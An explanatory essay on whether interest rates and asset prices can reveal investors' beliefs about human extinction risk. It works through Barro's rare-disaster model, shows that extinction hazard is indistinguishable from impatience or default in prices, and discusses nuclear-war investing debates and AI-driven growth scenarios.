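# Whether Market Prices Can Reveal the Risk of Human Extinction and Its Causes

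## What a long-term interest rate is made of

Human extinction risk is the probability that humanity ends within some period from any cause, such as nuclear war, an asteroid, a pandemic or artificial intelligence. Nobody can compute it from past frequencies, because extinction has never happened to humans, so published estimates rely on expert surveys and models of particular dangers. Some economists and forecasters hope to get another estimate from market prices, which are public and set by many people with money at stake. A loan due in thirty years is worth something to the lender only if somebody is alive to collect it. If investors feared that humanity might end before then, the interest they charge might reveal that fear.

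In standard economic theory, fear of human extinction raises the interest rate. But the rate also depends on how impatient lenders are, how fast they expect to grow richer, how unsure they are of that growth, and how much they worry about disasters they would survive. Some of these affect the rate far more than a realistic extinction risk would.

### A thirty-year bond

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. Suppose the UK government promises to pay £100 in thirty years, raised in line with inflation so that it buys what £100 buys today. In June 2026 the market return on thirty-year loans of this kind was 2.2% a year, according to Bank of England data reproduced in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026). Money that grows by 2.2% a year almost doubles in thirty years, so the promise costs about £52 today. A bond's yield is the yearly return implied by its price.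 If investors would pay only £40 for the same promise, its yield would be 3.1%.

Because the payment follows inflation, this yield approximates the real interest rate, r, which is the yearly return on a safe loan after inflation if the lender survives to collect it. Most bonds promise a fixed sum of money, so anyone who wants a real rate from them has to subtract an estimate of future inflation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) shows how much this estimate matters. In September 2023, US prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. Using one figure rather than the other changes the estimated real rate by one percentage point, as much as an extinction risk of 1% a year would. Inflation-linked bonds avoid the need for this estimate, though their yields still include some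 compensation for uncertainty about future rates and for the difficulty of selling a less widely traded bond.

The length of the loan matters too. A central bank can push real rates up or down for a year or two, because prices and wages adjust slowly to its decisions. Over decades prices and wages do adjust, so Chow and colleagues use long-term rates to infer people's expectations about growth and survival.

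### What a lender gives up

Someone can spend a little more money today, or lend it and spend the proceeds next year. What is the lowest return that would make lending worthwhile?

**Impatience** (ρ, also called pure time preference) is the yearly rate at which people discount future wellbeing merely because it comes later. More impatient lenders want a higher return. Impatience is hard to measure. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments that puts adults' average discount rate at about 33% a year, compared with roughly 5% in models of whole economies.

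**The extinction hazard** (δ) is the probability per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far, summed over all causes. A lender cannot use a repayment after extinction, so a 1% chance of extinction next year calls for about one extra percentage point of return. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a purely selfish person adds the chance of dying alone to the chance of dying with everyone else. Dying alone is much more likely, so it outweighs the extinction hazard. For someone who cares equally about every member of a family line, births offset individual deaths. If the family keeps a constant size, extinction is the only hazard left in its discount rate, because births cannot offset it.

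**Expected growth** (g) is the expected yearly growth of log consumption in the absence of disasters, which is close to ordinary percentage growth when the changes are small. People who expect to be richer next year have less reason to save, because an extra pound will matter less to them then. Risk aversion (θ) measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With θ = 3, a 2.5% rise in consumption makes an extra pound worth about 7% less to them, so lenders want a correspondingly higher return.

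**Uncertainty about growth** lowers the interest rate. Suppose next year's consumption is equally likely to be 10% above or 10% below today's. At θ = 3, an extra unit of consumption would be worth 25% less than today in the good case and 37% more in the bad one, or 6% more on average. People therefore save more as a precaution and accept a lower return. The volatility of growth, σ, measures this uncertainty.

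**A survivable disaster** is a large fall in consumption after which people, property and markets still exist. Its yearly probability is p and its size in log consumption is b. If consumption halves and θ = 3, an extra unit of consumption becomes eight times as valuable. This makes a bond that would still pay out in such a year much more attractive, so the prospect of a disaster lowers the interest rate. Extinction doesn't lower the rate in this way because nobody would be left to use the payment.

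### From the choice to the formula

The full formula follows from a model that the economist Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, built to explain why shares earn so much more than safe government debt. Its starting point is the lender's choice over two periods. Write C₀ for consumption today, C₁ for consumption next year, and u′(C) for the value of a little extra consumption at level C. Lending one unit costs u′(C₀) today. Next year it returns e^r units (e^r is simply one year's growth at the continuously compounded rate r). The lender multiplies their value by e^(−ρ) for impatience and by e^(−δ), the probability of surviving the year. If lending is just worthwhile, cost and benefit are equal:

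u′(C₀) = e^r × e^(−ρ) × e^(−δ) × E[u′(C₁)]

Here E is the average over the possible outcomes for consumption if humanity survives. If the right-hand side were larger, people would want to lend more. In Barro's model the economy consumes everything it produces, so people cannot all save more at once, and the interest rate falls until they no longer want to.

Now let u′(C) = C^(−θ), the usual way of giving risk aversion a constant value, and let x be next year's growth in log consumption. Dividing by u′(C₀) and taking logarithms leaves

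r = ρ + δ − ln E[e^(−θx)]

Everything about the future economy sits in the last term. If growth is certain to equal g, that term adds θg to the rate, and the result is what economists call the Ramsey rule with an extinction hazard added. If growth instead follows a bell curve around g with volatility σ, the average inside the brackets rises by a factor of e^(½θ²σ²), which takes ½θ²σ² off the rate. A disaster multiplies the value of an extra unit by e^(θb) and happens with probability p, so it raises the average by a further factor of 1 + p(e^(θb) − 1). For small p the logarithm of that factor is close to p(e^(θb) − 1). Altogether:

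**r = ρ + δ + θg − ½θ²σ² − p(e^(θb) − 1)**

Barro's baseline values give a sense of proportion. They set the extinction hazard to zero.

| Term | Barro's values | Effect on r, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience, ρ | 2% a year | +2.0 |
| Extinction hazard, δ | 0 | 0 |
| Expected growth, θg | θ = 3, g = 2.5% | +7.5 |
| Uncertainty, ½θ²σ² | σ = 2% | −0.2 |
| Survivable disaster, p(e^(θb) − 1) | p = 1%, consumption halves | −7.0 |

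The sum is 2.3%. (Barro reports 2.6%, from a version without the small-p approximation.) An extinction hazard of 0.1% a year would raise the rate to 2.4%, and a hazard of 1% would raise it to 3.3%. But the 2.3% is what remains after two large numbers nearly cancel, and nobody knows either number to within a percentage point. Raising expected growth from 2.5% to a little over 2.8% has the same effect on the rate as a 1% yearly chance of extinction.

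Economists also disagree on θ. Barro puts the usual range in finance at 2 to 4. Chow and colleagues give a range for people's willingness to shift consumption over time that corresponds to a θ of 0.5 to 5. With growth of 2%, the growth term alone could then be anywhere from 1 to 10 percentage points.

The direction of extinction risk's effect on the rate is better established than the size of the other terms. Chow and colleagues find that a higher risk of death raises real rates in several families of models, including ones with overlapping generations and ones where people face income risks they cannot insure against, as long as someone in the market anticipates the higher risk. Faster growth is less certain to raise the rate. It may not do so at all if people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, or if new products keep an extra pound as valuable as before.

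The condition that the lender survives also matters when comparing the formula with historical returns, because every recorded return comes from a world that did not end. Barro shows that if the average also included worlds that did end, with their returns counted as zero, the hazard would not affect the average, because the extra yield exactly offsets the chance of never being paid.

Economists often express the same reasoning with a stochastic discount factor (SDF), which is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state, divided by that state's probability. In the two-period example, the SDF is e^(−ρ) × (C₁/C₀)^(−θ) where humanity survives and zero where it does not. The price of any asset is the probability-weighted average of its payoff times the SDF in each state. A safe bond pays one unit in every state where anyone can collect, so its price is the average SDF.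 The risk-free rate should therefore be the same whatever asset or project someone wants to value, as Freeman and Groom say in their technical annexes.

### From a yearly hazard to a probability

A hazard is a rate per year, but most people want to know the chance of extinction by some date. If the hazard stays constant at δ, the probability of surviving T years is e^(−δT), so the probability of extinction within T years is 1 − e^(−δT).

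| Yearly hazard | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 25.9% | 63.2% |

A 1% annual risk of extinction does not add up to certain extinction over 100 years, because humanity faces each year's risk only if it has survived to that year.

The price of the thirty-year bond is proportional to the chance of survival. If the £52 price includes no extinction risk and everything else stays fixed, a hazard of 0.1% a year lowers the price to about £50.50, and a hazard of 1% a year to about £38.60. Small yearly hazards therefore noticeably lower the price of a long bond, provided investors believe in them and nothing else has changed.

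A constant hazard is a simplifying assumption. Some dangers, such as asteroids, persist from year to year, while others may be limited to a particular period. A hazard of 3% a year for ten years and zero afterwards produces the same thirty-year probability of extinction as 1% a year throughout, and the same thirty-year bond price. The yield on a ten-year bond would differ, rising by three percentage points in the first case and one in the second.

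### Rates that governments choose

The figure of 0.1% a year comes from the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the UK government in 2006. The review used it to discount the wellbeing of future generations. Stern saw no good reason to care less about people merely because they live later, so he allowed only for the chance that they will not exist. The figure was a judgement about that chance, not based on bond prices, so it would be circular to cite the discount rate Stern built on it as evidence of extinction risk.

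The same caution applies to policy discount rates in general. Lenders and borrowers agree on a market rate, whereas a government chooses a policy rate, possibly on ethical grounds, to weigh the future costs and benefits of projects such as a railway or a flood barrier. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the policy rate at 3.5%: 0.5% for impatience, 2% for growth, and 1% for "catastrophic risk". The 1% also covers disruption from natural disasters and a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with incomes, so it is not an official estimate of extinction risk alone. In a review commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom found that it mixes existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence "in unspecified quantities".

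They recommend keeping the 1%, but only as a premium for the riskiness of an ordinary project, and subtracting 0.5% from the risk-free rate for rare disasters. The disaster term is negative, as in the formula above, because people save more when they fear a slump that they expect to survive. Their calculation gives 1.875%, which they round to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. Because they consulted market rates before settling on 2%, its closeness to the market's figure is weak evidence that either one is right.

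Market yields also respond to things the formula leaves out. For years, UK inflation-linked bonds yielded much less than the Treasury's policy rate. Freeman and Groom attribute the gap to several specific influences on financial markets, including quantitative easing, the central bank's large purchases of bonds.

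## Why extinction risk looks like impatience in asset prices

Suppose central banks bought no bonds, and economists knew expected growth, risk aversion and the chance of survivable disasters exactly. They could subtract those terms from the real interest rate to get ρ + δ, impatience plus the extinction hazard. But economists still could not separate the two, even using share prices, options and house prices.

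The argument goes like this:

1. After extinction, an asset is worth nothing to its holder.
2. The extinction hazard does not change what assets pay, or how much people consume, if humanity survives.
3. Nobody observes impatience separately from the extinction hazard.
4. So prices depend on ρ and δ only through their sum, and nobody can work out δ from prices alone.

Take an asset that pays Y in T years. Discounting the payment in the same way as the one-year loan's gives its price, where the average covers only the futures in which humanity survives:

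V = e^(−ρT) × e^(−δT) × E[(C_T/C₀)^(−θ) × Y | survival]

The first two factors multiply to e^(−(ρ+δ)T). Moving a percentage point from δ to ρ therefore leaves the price V unchanged for any Y, such as a fixed sum, a company's dividend, the rent on a house, or a contract that pays only in a recession.

Some economists use a single term for both impatience and the probability of death. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish do this in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they write the interest rate as impatience plus a growth term. Combining the two doesn't change the calculated asset prices.

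### Two worlds with the same prices

Suppose two worlds share Barro's baseline values for growth, risk aversion and survivable disasters. In one, people are impatient and humanity faces no risk of extinction. In the other, people care about the future as much as the present but correctly believe that humanity has a 2% chance of going extinct each year.

| | Impatient and safe | Patient and endangered |
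|---|---|---|
| Impatience, ρ | 2% | 0 |
| Extinction hazard, δ | 0 | 2% |
| Safe real return | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Expected return on shares | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Share price as a multiple of yearly earnings | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Price today of £100 in thirty years | £46 | £46 |
| Chance of extinction within thirty years | 0% | 45% |

Asset prices alone cannot show whether investors are impatient or fear extinction. This is a case of observational equivalence, which means that two different sets of beliefs and preferences produce exactly the same prices. Traders could not reveal the difference by creating a new asset. Insurance against extinction would be worthless either way, because nobody would be left to claim the payout. Learning what investors fear would require evidence other than prices, such as their answers to a survey.

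Comparing bonds of different lengths does not separate extinction risk from impatience. A ten-year yield and a thirty-year yield together show how the sum ρ + δ changes with the horizon. If the sum were 3% a year for the first ten years and zero afterwards, investors might be expecting a dangerous decade, or they might be impatient about the near future and patient about the distant one. Growiec and Prettner note that many experiments have found a pattern of impatience like this, called present bias.

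Impatience can't explain every price pattern that extinction risk could produce. If everybody knew the date on which humanity would end, loans due before that date would carry no extinction premium, and loans due after it would be worthless. No believable kind of impatience would produce such a sudden drop in value. But ruling out impatience here requires a judgement about how people think, which doesn't come from the prices.

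### Barro's end of the world

In the 2005 working paper behind the interest-rate formula, Barro separates disasters that people survive from what he calls the end of the world, giving all-out nuclear war and an asteroid collision as examples of the latter. He assigns the end of the world its own yearly probability, q, which is the extinction hazard δ.

In his model, a higher δ raises the return on safe debt and the expected return on shares by the same amount. The difference between the two returns is the equity premium, and it comes to

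θσ² + p(e^(θb) − 1)(1 − e^(−b))

Neither δ nor ρ appears in it. People who fear a depression want to swap shares for safe bonds, because the bonds will go on paying. People who fear extinction have no reason to swap, since shares and bonds would be equally useless, but they do have a reason to save less. Returns on all assets then rise until people are willing to hold the assets that exist.

Share prices fall when the extinction hazard rises. In Barro's baseline economy, a hazard of 1% a year lowers the price of shares from 24.7 to 19.6 times earnings. Barro took the lower figure from a column of results in which impatience is one percentage point higher, because the two changes are equivalent in his model. A fall in share prices is therefore no better at isolating extinction risk than a rise in bond yields.

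Barro remarks that a general loss of property rights has the same effect on asset prices as the end of the world, so one risk can be mistaken for the other. A revolution might cancel every bond and share, for example, but people would go on working and eating, and output need not fall. The economy in Barro's model consists of fruit trees, so he pictures a "tree reform" that hands the trees to new owners at random. An investor values a payment by multiplying its size by how much it will matter. The product is zero whether extinction leaves nobody to want the payment or a general default stops it from arriving. The effect is also proportional to the loss, so a 1% chance of losing everything moves prices as much as a 2% chance of losing half.

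Early in both world wars and the Korean War, US real interest rates were low and so were share prices relative to earnings. Barro's model can produce this combination if a war raises the chance of survivable disasters and also raises q from zero to 2.5% a year. If q were literally the annual chance of extinction, 2.5% would mean a 53% chance that humanity ends within thirty years. Barro says that fear of default is probably the better interpretation.

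Real defaults rarely affect every asset. Barro mentions gold, diamonds, Swiss bank accounts and people's own skills as assets that would do better than stocks and bonds in a major war. If investors feared that sort of default, they would pay more for gold relative to bonds, and comparing the two prices might reveal their fear. Extinction would make all assets worthless, so this comparison would not reveal fear of it.

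A long record of returns can't separate extinction risk from impatience either. With company bonds, an analyst can compare the yields that companies promised with what lenders actually received, and the shortfall shows how much of the yield was compensation for default. Extinction never appears in the records as a shortfall, because only a world that survives has records. If humanity survives a century with a 1% annual risk of extinction, its records will show that lenders earned an extra percentage point every year and lost nothing to extinction, just as they would if people had been more impatient instead.

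### Why comparing assets does not help

Economists often interpret an ambiguous price by comparing it with another. For example, they use the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds to help estimate expected inflation. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) proves a result implying that no comparison between assets that pay on the same date can recover the extinction hazard. The proof does not need Barro's assumption that one representative person sets all prices, or his assumptions about growth.

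Andrews and Farboodi use the stochastic discount factor (SDF). Finance theory normally assumes that the SDF is positive in every state, because otherwise someone could get a chance at a future payment for free. They allow it to be zero, as it is after extinction.

Take two assets that each make a single payment, on the same date. Call the payments Y and Y′, and write M for the SDF on that date. The price of the first asset is the average of M × Y over all possible futures. Futures in which M is zero add nothing to this average. So if s is the probability that M is above zero,

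price of Y = s × E[MY | M > 0]

price of Y′ = s × E[MY′ | M > 0]

Dividing one price by the other cancels s, so the ratio depends only on investors' beliefs about scenarios in which payments are still worth having.

Suppose a thirty-year bond costs £52 and a claim on a company's dividend in the year the bond matures costs £26 when nobody expects extinction. Then everyone comes to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction before the payment date, and no other belief changes. The bond falls to £46.80 and the dividend claim to £23.40, so the bond still costs twice as much as the claim.

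The two payments have to fall on the same date. An ordinary share pays dividends over many years, so a higher extinction risk lowers its price more than it lowers the price of a one-year bond. Greater impatience does the same, so the ratio of share prices to short-term bond prices doesn't distinguish extinction risk from impatience.

Andrews and Farboodi point out that M could also be zero if AI led to a post-scarcity economy. Everyone could then consume as much as they liked, so an extra pound would be worth nothing. In their model, this has the same effect on asset prices as an existential disaster. So even an analyst who somehow knew ρ and could rule out default could not tell from prices whether investors expected extinction or unlimited plenty.

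If the ratio changes, something other than the probability of a zero SDF must have changed. Andrews and Farboodi apply this test to US bond prices.

### How much extinction fits a 2% interest rate

How large a hazard could an ordinary interest rate conceal? Let the real interest rate be 2% and the volatility of growth 2%. Let a survivable disaster lower log consumption by 0.4, which is a fall of about a third. Rearranging the interest-rate formula gives

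ρ + δ = r − θg + ½θ²σ² + p(e^(θb) − 1)

With a risk aversion of 2, expected growth of 1.5% and a 1% yearly chance of a survivable disaster, the right-hand side is 2 − 3 + 0.08 + 1.23, or about 0.31% a year. The implied chance of extinction within thirty years ranges from zero, if all of this is impatience, to about 9%, if all of it is extinction hazard.

Other values for the remaining terms would also be reasonable. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) counted 60 cases in which output per person fell by at least 15%, across 35 countries over a hundred years, which implies a 1.7% chance of disaster per country each year. The table uses this probability in one row and varies growth and risk aversion in two others.

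| Assumptions | ρ + δ, per year | Extinction within 30 years, if it is all hazard | If it is all impatience |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 2, g = 1.5%, p = 1% | 0.31% | 9% | 0% |
| θ = 2, g = 1.5%, p = 1.7% | 1.16% | 29% | 0% |
| θ = 2, g = 1%, p = 1% | 1.31% | 32% | 0% |
| θ = 1, g = 1.5%, p = 1% | 1.01% | 26% | 0% |

The interest rate is 2% in every row. Half a percentage point less growth turns 9% into 32%. Economists could in principle narrow that uncertainty with better forecasts, but this would not narrow the gap between the last two columns, because within any row, every probability from zero up to the figure in the third column fits the same prices.

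Subtracting a value for impatience borrowed from elsewhere doesn't give a usable extinction hazard here. Both the roughly 5% a year that is common in models of whole economies and Barro's 2% are larger than ρ + δ in every row, so subtracting either would leave a negative hazard, which is impossible. That result means that the borrowed value or one of the other assumptions is wrong for this example, not that humanity is safe, and the interest rate can't be used to tell which assumption is wrong.

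### Changes, ceilings and hazards that come with growth

If impatience is a stable trait, subtracting last year's interest rate from this year's removes ρ, which is a good reason to study changes in yields rather than their level. But a rise in the rate doesn't by itself show that the extinction hazard has risen, because other influences on the rate can change too. Suppose the rate in the first row of the table rises from 2% to 2.5%. The extinction hazard may have gone up by half a point. Expected growth may instead have risen from 1.5% to 1.75%, or the chance of a survivable disaster may have fallen from 1% to 0.6%. Investors may also have become more worried about default.

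Impatience may not be so stable either. Growiec and Prettner stress that estimates of it depend heavily on context, and cite an experiment in which people appeared more patient in natural landscapes than in urban ones. They also point out that people's discount rates depend on their beliefs about the hazard, not on the hazard itself. If a frightening report led investors to take seriously a danger that had existed for decades, interest rates would rise even though the danger had not changed. And if investors dismissed a growing danger because nothing like it had ever happened, rates would not respond.

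The interest rate r might at least set an upper limit on extinction risk. People presumably don't prefer later wellbeing to earlier wellbeing, so impatience is not negative, and growth raises the rate. It seems to follow that δ can be no larger than r. At an interest rate of 2%, the chance of extinction within thirty years could then be at most 45%.

This overlooks the two terms that lower the rate, uncertainty and survivable disasters. If they lower it by more than growth raises it, the hazard can be larger than the rate. With a risk aversion of 3, growth of 1% and a disaster probability of 1.7%, an interest rate of 2% is consistent with a hazard of 3.1% a year, or a 61% chance of extinction within thirty years. According to Barro, the expected real return on short-term US debt often became negative during wars, so if the rate were a ceiling on the hazard, the probability of extinction would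 have been below zero.

The correct ceiling is the whole right-hand side of the rearranged formula, but any estimate of it is only as good as the estimates of growth, risk aversion and the chance of survivable disasters.

The more interesting objection is to the premise that the hazard is unrelated to how well off the survivors are. Andrews and Farboodi make a similar assumption in their simplest model and admit that it probably fails. More effective AI might bring both faster growth and an earlier date after which assets no longer matter.

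Suppose that investors are perfectly patient, that their risk aversion is 2, and that they see two equally likely futures, one with thirty years of 1% growth and the other a boom with thirty years of 3% growth. A promise of £100 in thirty years then costs £35.71. Now add a 20% chance that the boom ends in extinction before the thirty years are up, with no such risk under slow growth. The overall probability of extinction is 10%, but the bond falls by less than 5%, to £34.05, because investors would have been so rich in the boom that they placed little value on being repaid in it. A claim on a fixed share of the whole economy's consumption in that year falls by about 7%, because it would have paid more in the boom. The extinction risk therefore changes the ratio of the two prices.

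Prices still don't show whether investors fear an extinction risk that comes with growth or are just impatient and more pessimistic about growth. Suppose some investors see no risk of extinction, but put the probability of the boom at 44% instead of 50% and are impatient enough to take 10% off the value of anything thirty years away. They would pay exactly the same as investors who fear extinction for the bond, the claim on consumption, and any other payment on that date whose size depends on which future arrives. This follows from the proof about price ratios. Prices reflect the probability of the boom among futures where somebody is left to collect, and for the investors who fear extinction that probability is also 44%.

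### Staying in stocks under a nuclear threat

In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, the investment strategist Peter Berezin gave clients advice that follows the same logic. His note for BCA Research, *Rising Risk Of A Nuclear Apocalypse*, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within twelve months at 10%, though Business Insider quotes the firm as saying that any such estimate has "a huge margin of error". He still advised investors to stay bullish on stocks for the year, because the size and composition of their portfolios wouldn't matter if a missile were heading towards them.

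Some outlets took this to mean that stocks would rise in a nuclear war. Berezin told a careers website that he meant nothing of the kind, as eFinancialCareers' *Ex-Goldman Sachs economist* (2022) reports. In a nuclear war everything would fall, and there would be no way to hedge against it. All that investors could do was prepare for the other outcome, to which he gave a 90% probability. He expected markets to crash at first and then recover. (He had also bought a couple of bottles of potassium iodide.)

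The economist Willem Buiter (2022) disagreed in a column. He accepted that nobody can hedge an apocalypse, but argued that it still affects what stocks are worth. A company's fair value is the present value of its expected profits, and that expectation has to include the possibility of a future without profits. If investors ignored that possibility, stocks were overpriced, in what Buiter called an "apocalypse-denial bubble".

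Berezin was right that the 10% risk gave investors no basis for choosing between assets that would all become worthless together, but it should still affect the prices of those assets. An asset with a 10% chance of becoming worthless has to return about 11% more in the remaining cases to break even. If prices had already fallen far enough to offer that return, investors who survived the year would earn it, so there was a case for buying, but if prices had not fallen, survivors would get no reward for the risk.

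This makes calm markets hard to interpret. Investors may be calm because they think extinction is very unlikely. But a fund manager who has to hold some asset, and who follows Berezin's advice to "largely ignore existential risk" when investing, might believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still trade as though there were none. If enough investors did this, a low yield would be weak evidence of what they feared.

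The advice also depends on the kind of war. CFA Institute's *Nuclear Conflict* (2022), an article for investment professionals, objects that a limited nuclear exchange could kill thousands or even millions of people without ending life on earth. The survivors would still care about their jobs and savings, and it would matter a lot whether they had held stocks or safe bonds.

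## Disasters that people survive move interest rates the other way

Fear of a disaster that people would survive lowers interest rates, because a bond that still pays out is worth most to people who have become poorer. Fear of extinction raises rates, so a threat that could end either way, such as a nuclear war, has opposing effects that can cancel out.

A survivable disaster often moves interest rates more than an equally likely extinction would. At a risk aversion of 2, a fall in consumption of about a third (b = 0.4) makes money 2.2 times as valuable. Each percentage point of yearly probability of such a disaster lowers the interest rate by about 1.2 percentage points, whereas a percentage point of extinction hazard raises it by only one.

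### Rietz's crash

Economists began studying survivable disasters because of a puzzle about shares. Between 1889 and 1978, US shares returned about 7% a year after inflation, while safe short-term debt returned 0.8%. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that a standard model could explain very little of this gap, which is called the equity premium. With the safe rate held between 0% and 4%, the model produced a premium of at most about 0.4 percentage points, because consumption in it varied too little from year to year to make shares very risky.

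Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, kept their model and added a rare crash. In one version, output falls to half its normal level in a single year, then grows at the normal rate from that lower level. With a 0.3% yearly chance of a crash and a risk aversion of 5.3, the model gives a safe return of 0.9% and an equity premium of 6.2%, close to the historical figures. On this account, shareholders had been earning extra returns for bearing the risk of crashes that happened not to occur.

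The crash had to be severe, because if it cut output by only a quarter, Rietz needed a yearly probability of around 1% and a risk aversion above 8, which most economists would consider too high. Mehra and Prescott replied in *The equity risk premium: A solution?* (1988), asking for historical evidence that disasters of this size happen and some measurement of how likely they are.

### Barro's sixty contractions

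Barro looked for that evidence in 2006. He found 60 falls in output per person, which ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%. The largest were in Germany and Greece during the 1940s. Of the 60, 18 came with the Second World War, 16 with the Great Depression, 13 with the First World War and two with the Spanish Civil War. The other 11 were later depressions in Latin America and Asia. He left out five slumps that followed the world wars. US output per person, for example, fell by 28% between 1944 and 1947 as the government stopped buying weapons, but consumer spending did not fall.

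Barro puts the yearly probability of a disaster at 1.5% to 2%, with a central figure of 1.7%, and calculates how fear of such disasters would affect returns. The figures below allow for some default by governments but not for company debt, which makes shares riskier.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Risk aversion | Expected safe return | Equity premium, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12.7% | 0.2 |
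| 1.7% | 4 | 3.5% | 3.6 |
| 2.5% | 4 | −0.7% | 5.2 |
| 1.7% | 3 | 6.1% | 1.6 |

Adding a realistic amount of company debt raises the predicted gap between stock returns and the safe return from 3.6 to 5.4 percentage points, not far from the historical figure of roughly 7. But raising the chance of disaster by less than one percentage point lowers the safe return from 3.5% to below zero. A small error in the estimated chance of survivable disasters could therefore hide an extinction risk of several per cent a year.

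The largest contractions account for most of the effect. At a risk aversion of 4, a 29% fall in consumption makes money about four times as valuable, and a 64% fall makes it about sixty times as valuable. Records of the worst disasters are also the most likely to be missing, because economies close to total destruction rarely leave usable data, as *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011) notes. With better records for 40 countries and a lower disaster threshold of 10%, the paper puts the yearly chance of entering a disaster at about 3.7%, roughly double the earlier figure. The average fall was smaller, about 21%, and using a 10% threshold instead of 15% made little difference to the equity premium.

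Barro's basic model also assumes that lost output never comes back. Barro and Ursua report that models with recoveries produce a smaller equity premium. Recoveries should also weaken the effect on long-term interest rates. If people expect their incomes to have recovered by the time a thirty-year bond matures, they have less reason to value its payment highly.

### When the two effects cancel

Mehra and Prescott also used the risk of nuclear war to argue against Rietz. The perceived risk must have been low before 1945, and higher before the Cuban missile crisis than after it. If fear of disaster lowers interest rates, rates should have moved in the opposite direction to the perceived risk, but they did not.

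Barro answered that a nuclear war might leave the government unable to repay its debt, or end the world. Either possibility raises the interest rate, so the theory makes no clear prediction about the missile crisis. His answer is sound, but it means a flat interest rate in 1962 would not show that investors were calm.

A formula shows when the effects cancel. Suppose a threat has a yearly probability h. It causes extinction in a share x of cases and a survivable disaster of size b in the rest. The threat adds hx to the extinction hazard and h(1 − x) to the chance of a survivable disaster. Putting both into the interest-rate formula gives

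**change in r = h[x − (1 − x)(e^(θb) − 1)]**

The bracket is zero when

**x = 1 − e^(−θb)**

With θ = 2 and b = 0.4, that share is 55%. If investors think 55% of the threat's possible outcomes end in extinction, the threat's probability has no effect on the interest rate. A 1% yearly probability of the threat occurring would then mean about a 15% chance of extinction within thirty years, and a 3% yearly probability would mean about 39%. In both cases, the interest rate would be the same as if there were no threat.

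Below the break-even share, fear of the threat lowers the interest rate. Above it, fear raises the rate. The share depends on how bad the survivable version would be and on risk aversion:

| Fall in consumption if people survive | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29%, the average of Barro's cases | 50% | 64% | 75% |
| 33% (b = 0.4) | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| 64%, the largest of Barro's cases | 87% | 95% | 98% |

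Most of these shares are high. If investors thought that a nuclear war had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and would otherwise halve consumption, a greater fear of war would lower interest rates at every level of risk aversion in the table. An analyst might then conclude from the lower rate that investors saw less risk of extinction, when they actually saw more. Barro's 2005 values correspond to the middle entry in the third row. He notes that with those values, the safe rate falls unless the extinction hazard rises by more than seven times as much as the chance of a survivable disaster.

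The equity premium helps somewhat, because it responds to the risk of survivable disasters but not to the risk of extinction. In the 55% case, a threat with a yearly probability of 1% would not change the safe rate but would raise the equity premium by about 0.2 percentage points. However, a slightly higher chance of an ordinary depression could cause the same increase, even with no extinction risk.

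Testing these claims against history requires a measure of the threat that does not come from prices. Barro considered the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when its experts see more danger. He rejected it because he thought the settings reflected an ideology that equates toughness with a higher risk of nuclear war.

Actual movements in yields usually have other explanations too. The yield on ten-year TIPS (US Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation) averaged 3.8% from January 1997 to August 2001 and 2.2% from October 2001 to August 2005. Barro thinks the yield fell because the attacks of September 2001 and the wars that followed made people more afraid of a disaster they would survive. But in his data, the yield had already dropped from 4.2% in May 2000 to 3.3% just before the attacks, perhaps because the internet boom had ended.

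### When governments default

The example so far has a bond that pays in full after a survivable disaster. Actual government debt has held up much better in depressions than in wars. During the Great Depression, short-term government debt earned an average of 7.5% a year after inflation in the eight countries for which Barro has data, while shares lost about 15% a year. During the Second World War, this debt lost 18% a year in five countries and shares lost 13.5%. Governments rarely refused to pay; more often, high inflation made the repayments almost worthless.

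Let L be the fraction of the payment that lenders expect to lose if a survivable disaster happens. The change in the yield that the bond promises is then

h[x − (1 − x)((1 − L)e^(θb) − 1)]

Barro estimates that governments partly defaulted in about 40% of his disasters, and assumes that lenders in those cases lost the same fraction as the economy did. If the economy shrinks by a third, L is about 13%, and the break-even share drops from 55% to 48%. If lenders expect to lose more than 55% of the payment, even a threat that nobody thinks could cause extinction will raise the promised yield. If they expect to lose everything, the yield rises by h regardless of x.

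Inflation-linked bonds protect lenders from the usual form of wartime default, but a government could still change the terms. Before the 1930s, many US bonds promised repayment in gold or its equivalent, also to protect lenders from a fall in the value of money. The US government cancelled those promises during the Depression.

### Why a price is not a probability

The price of a payment equals the probability of receiving it multiplied by what money will be worth at the time. So even when somebody will be left to collect, the price does not directly show how likely investors think the payment is.

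If there is a 1% chance that consumption halves next year and risk aversion is 3, money would be eight times as valuable in the disaster as in normal times. Ignoring impatience and growth, a contract that pays £1 only if consumption halves would then cost 8p. A safe bond that pays £1 whatever happens would cost £1.07, of which 99p comes from the normal case and 8p from the disaster. Dividing 8p by £1.07 gives a risk-neutral probability of 7.5%, more than seven times the actual probability. The risk-neutral probability is the one that prices would imply if investors valued money equally in good and bad times.

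An analyst who knew that risk aversion was 3 could work back from the risk-neutral probability of 7.5% to the actual probability of 1%. With a risk aversion of 2, the same price would imply an actual probability of 2%, and with a risk aversion of 4 it would imply 0.5%. Risk-neutral probabilities exaggerate the chance of survivable disasters, but the risk-neutral probability of extinction is always zero, because money would have no value to anyone after it.

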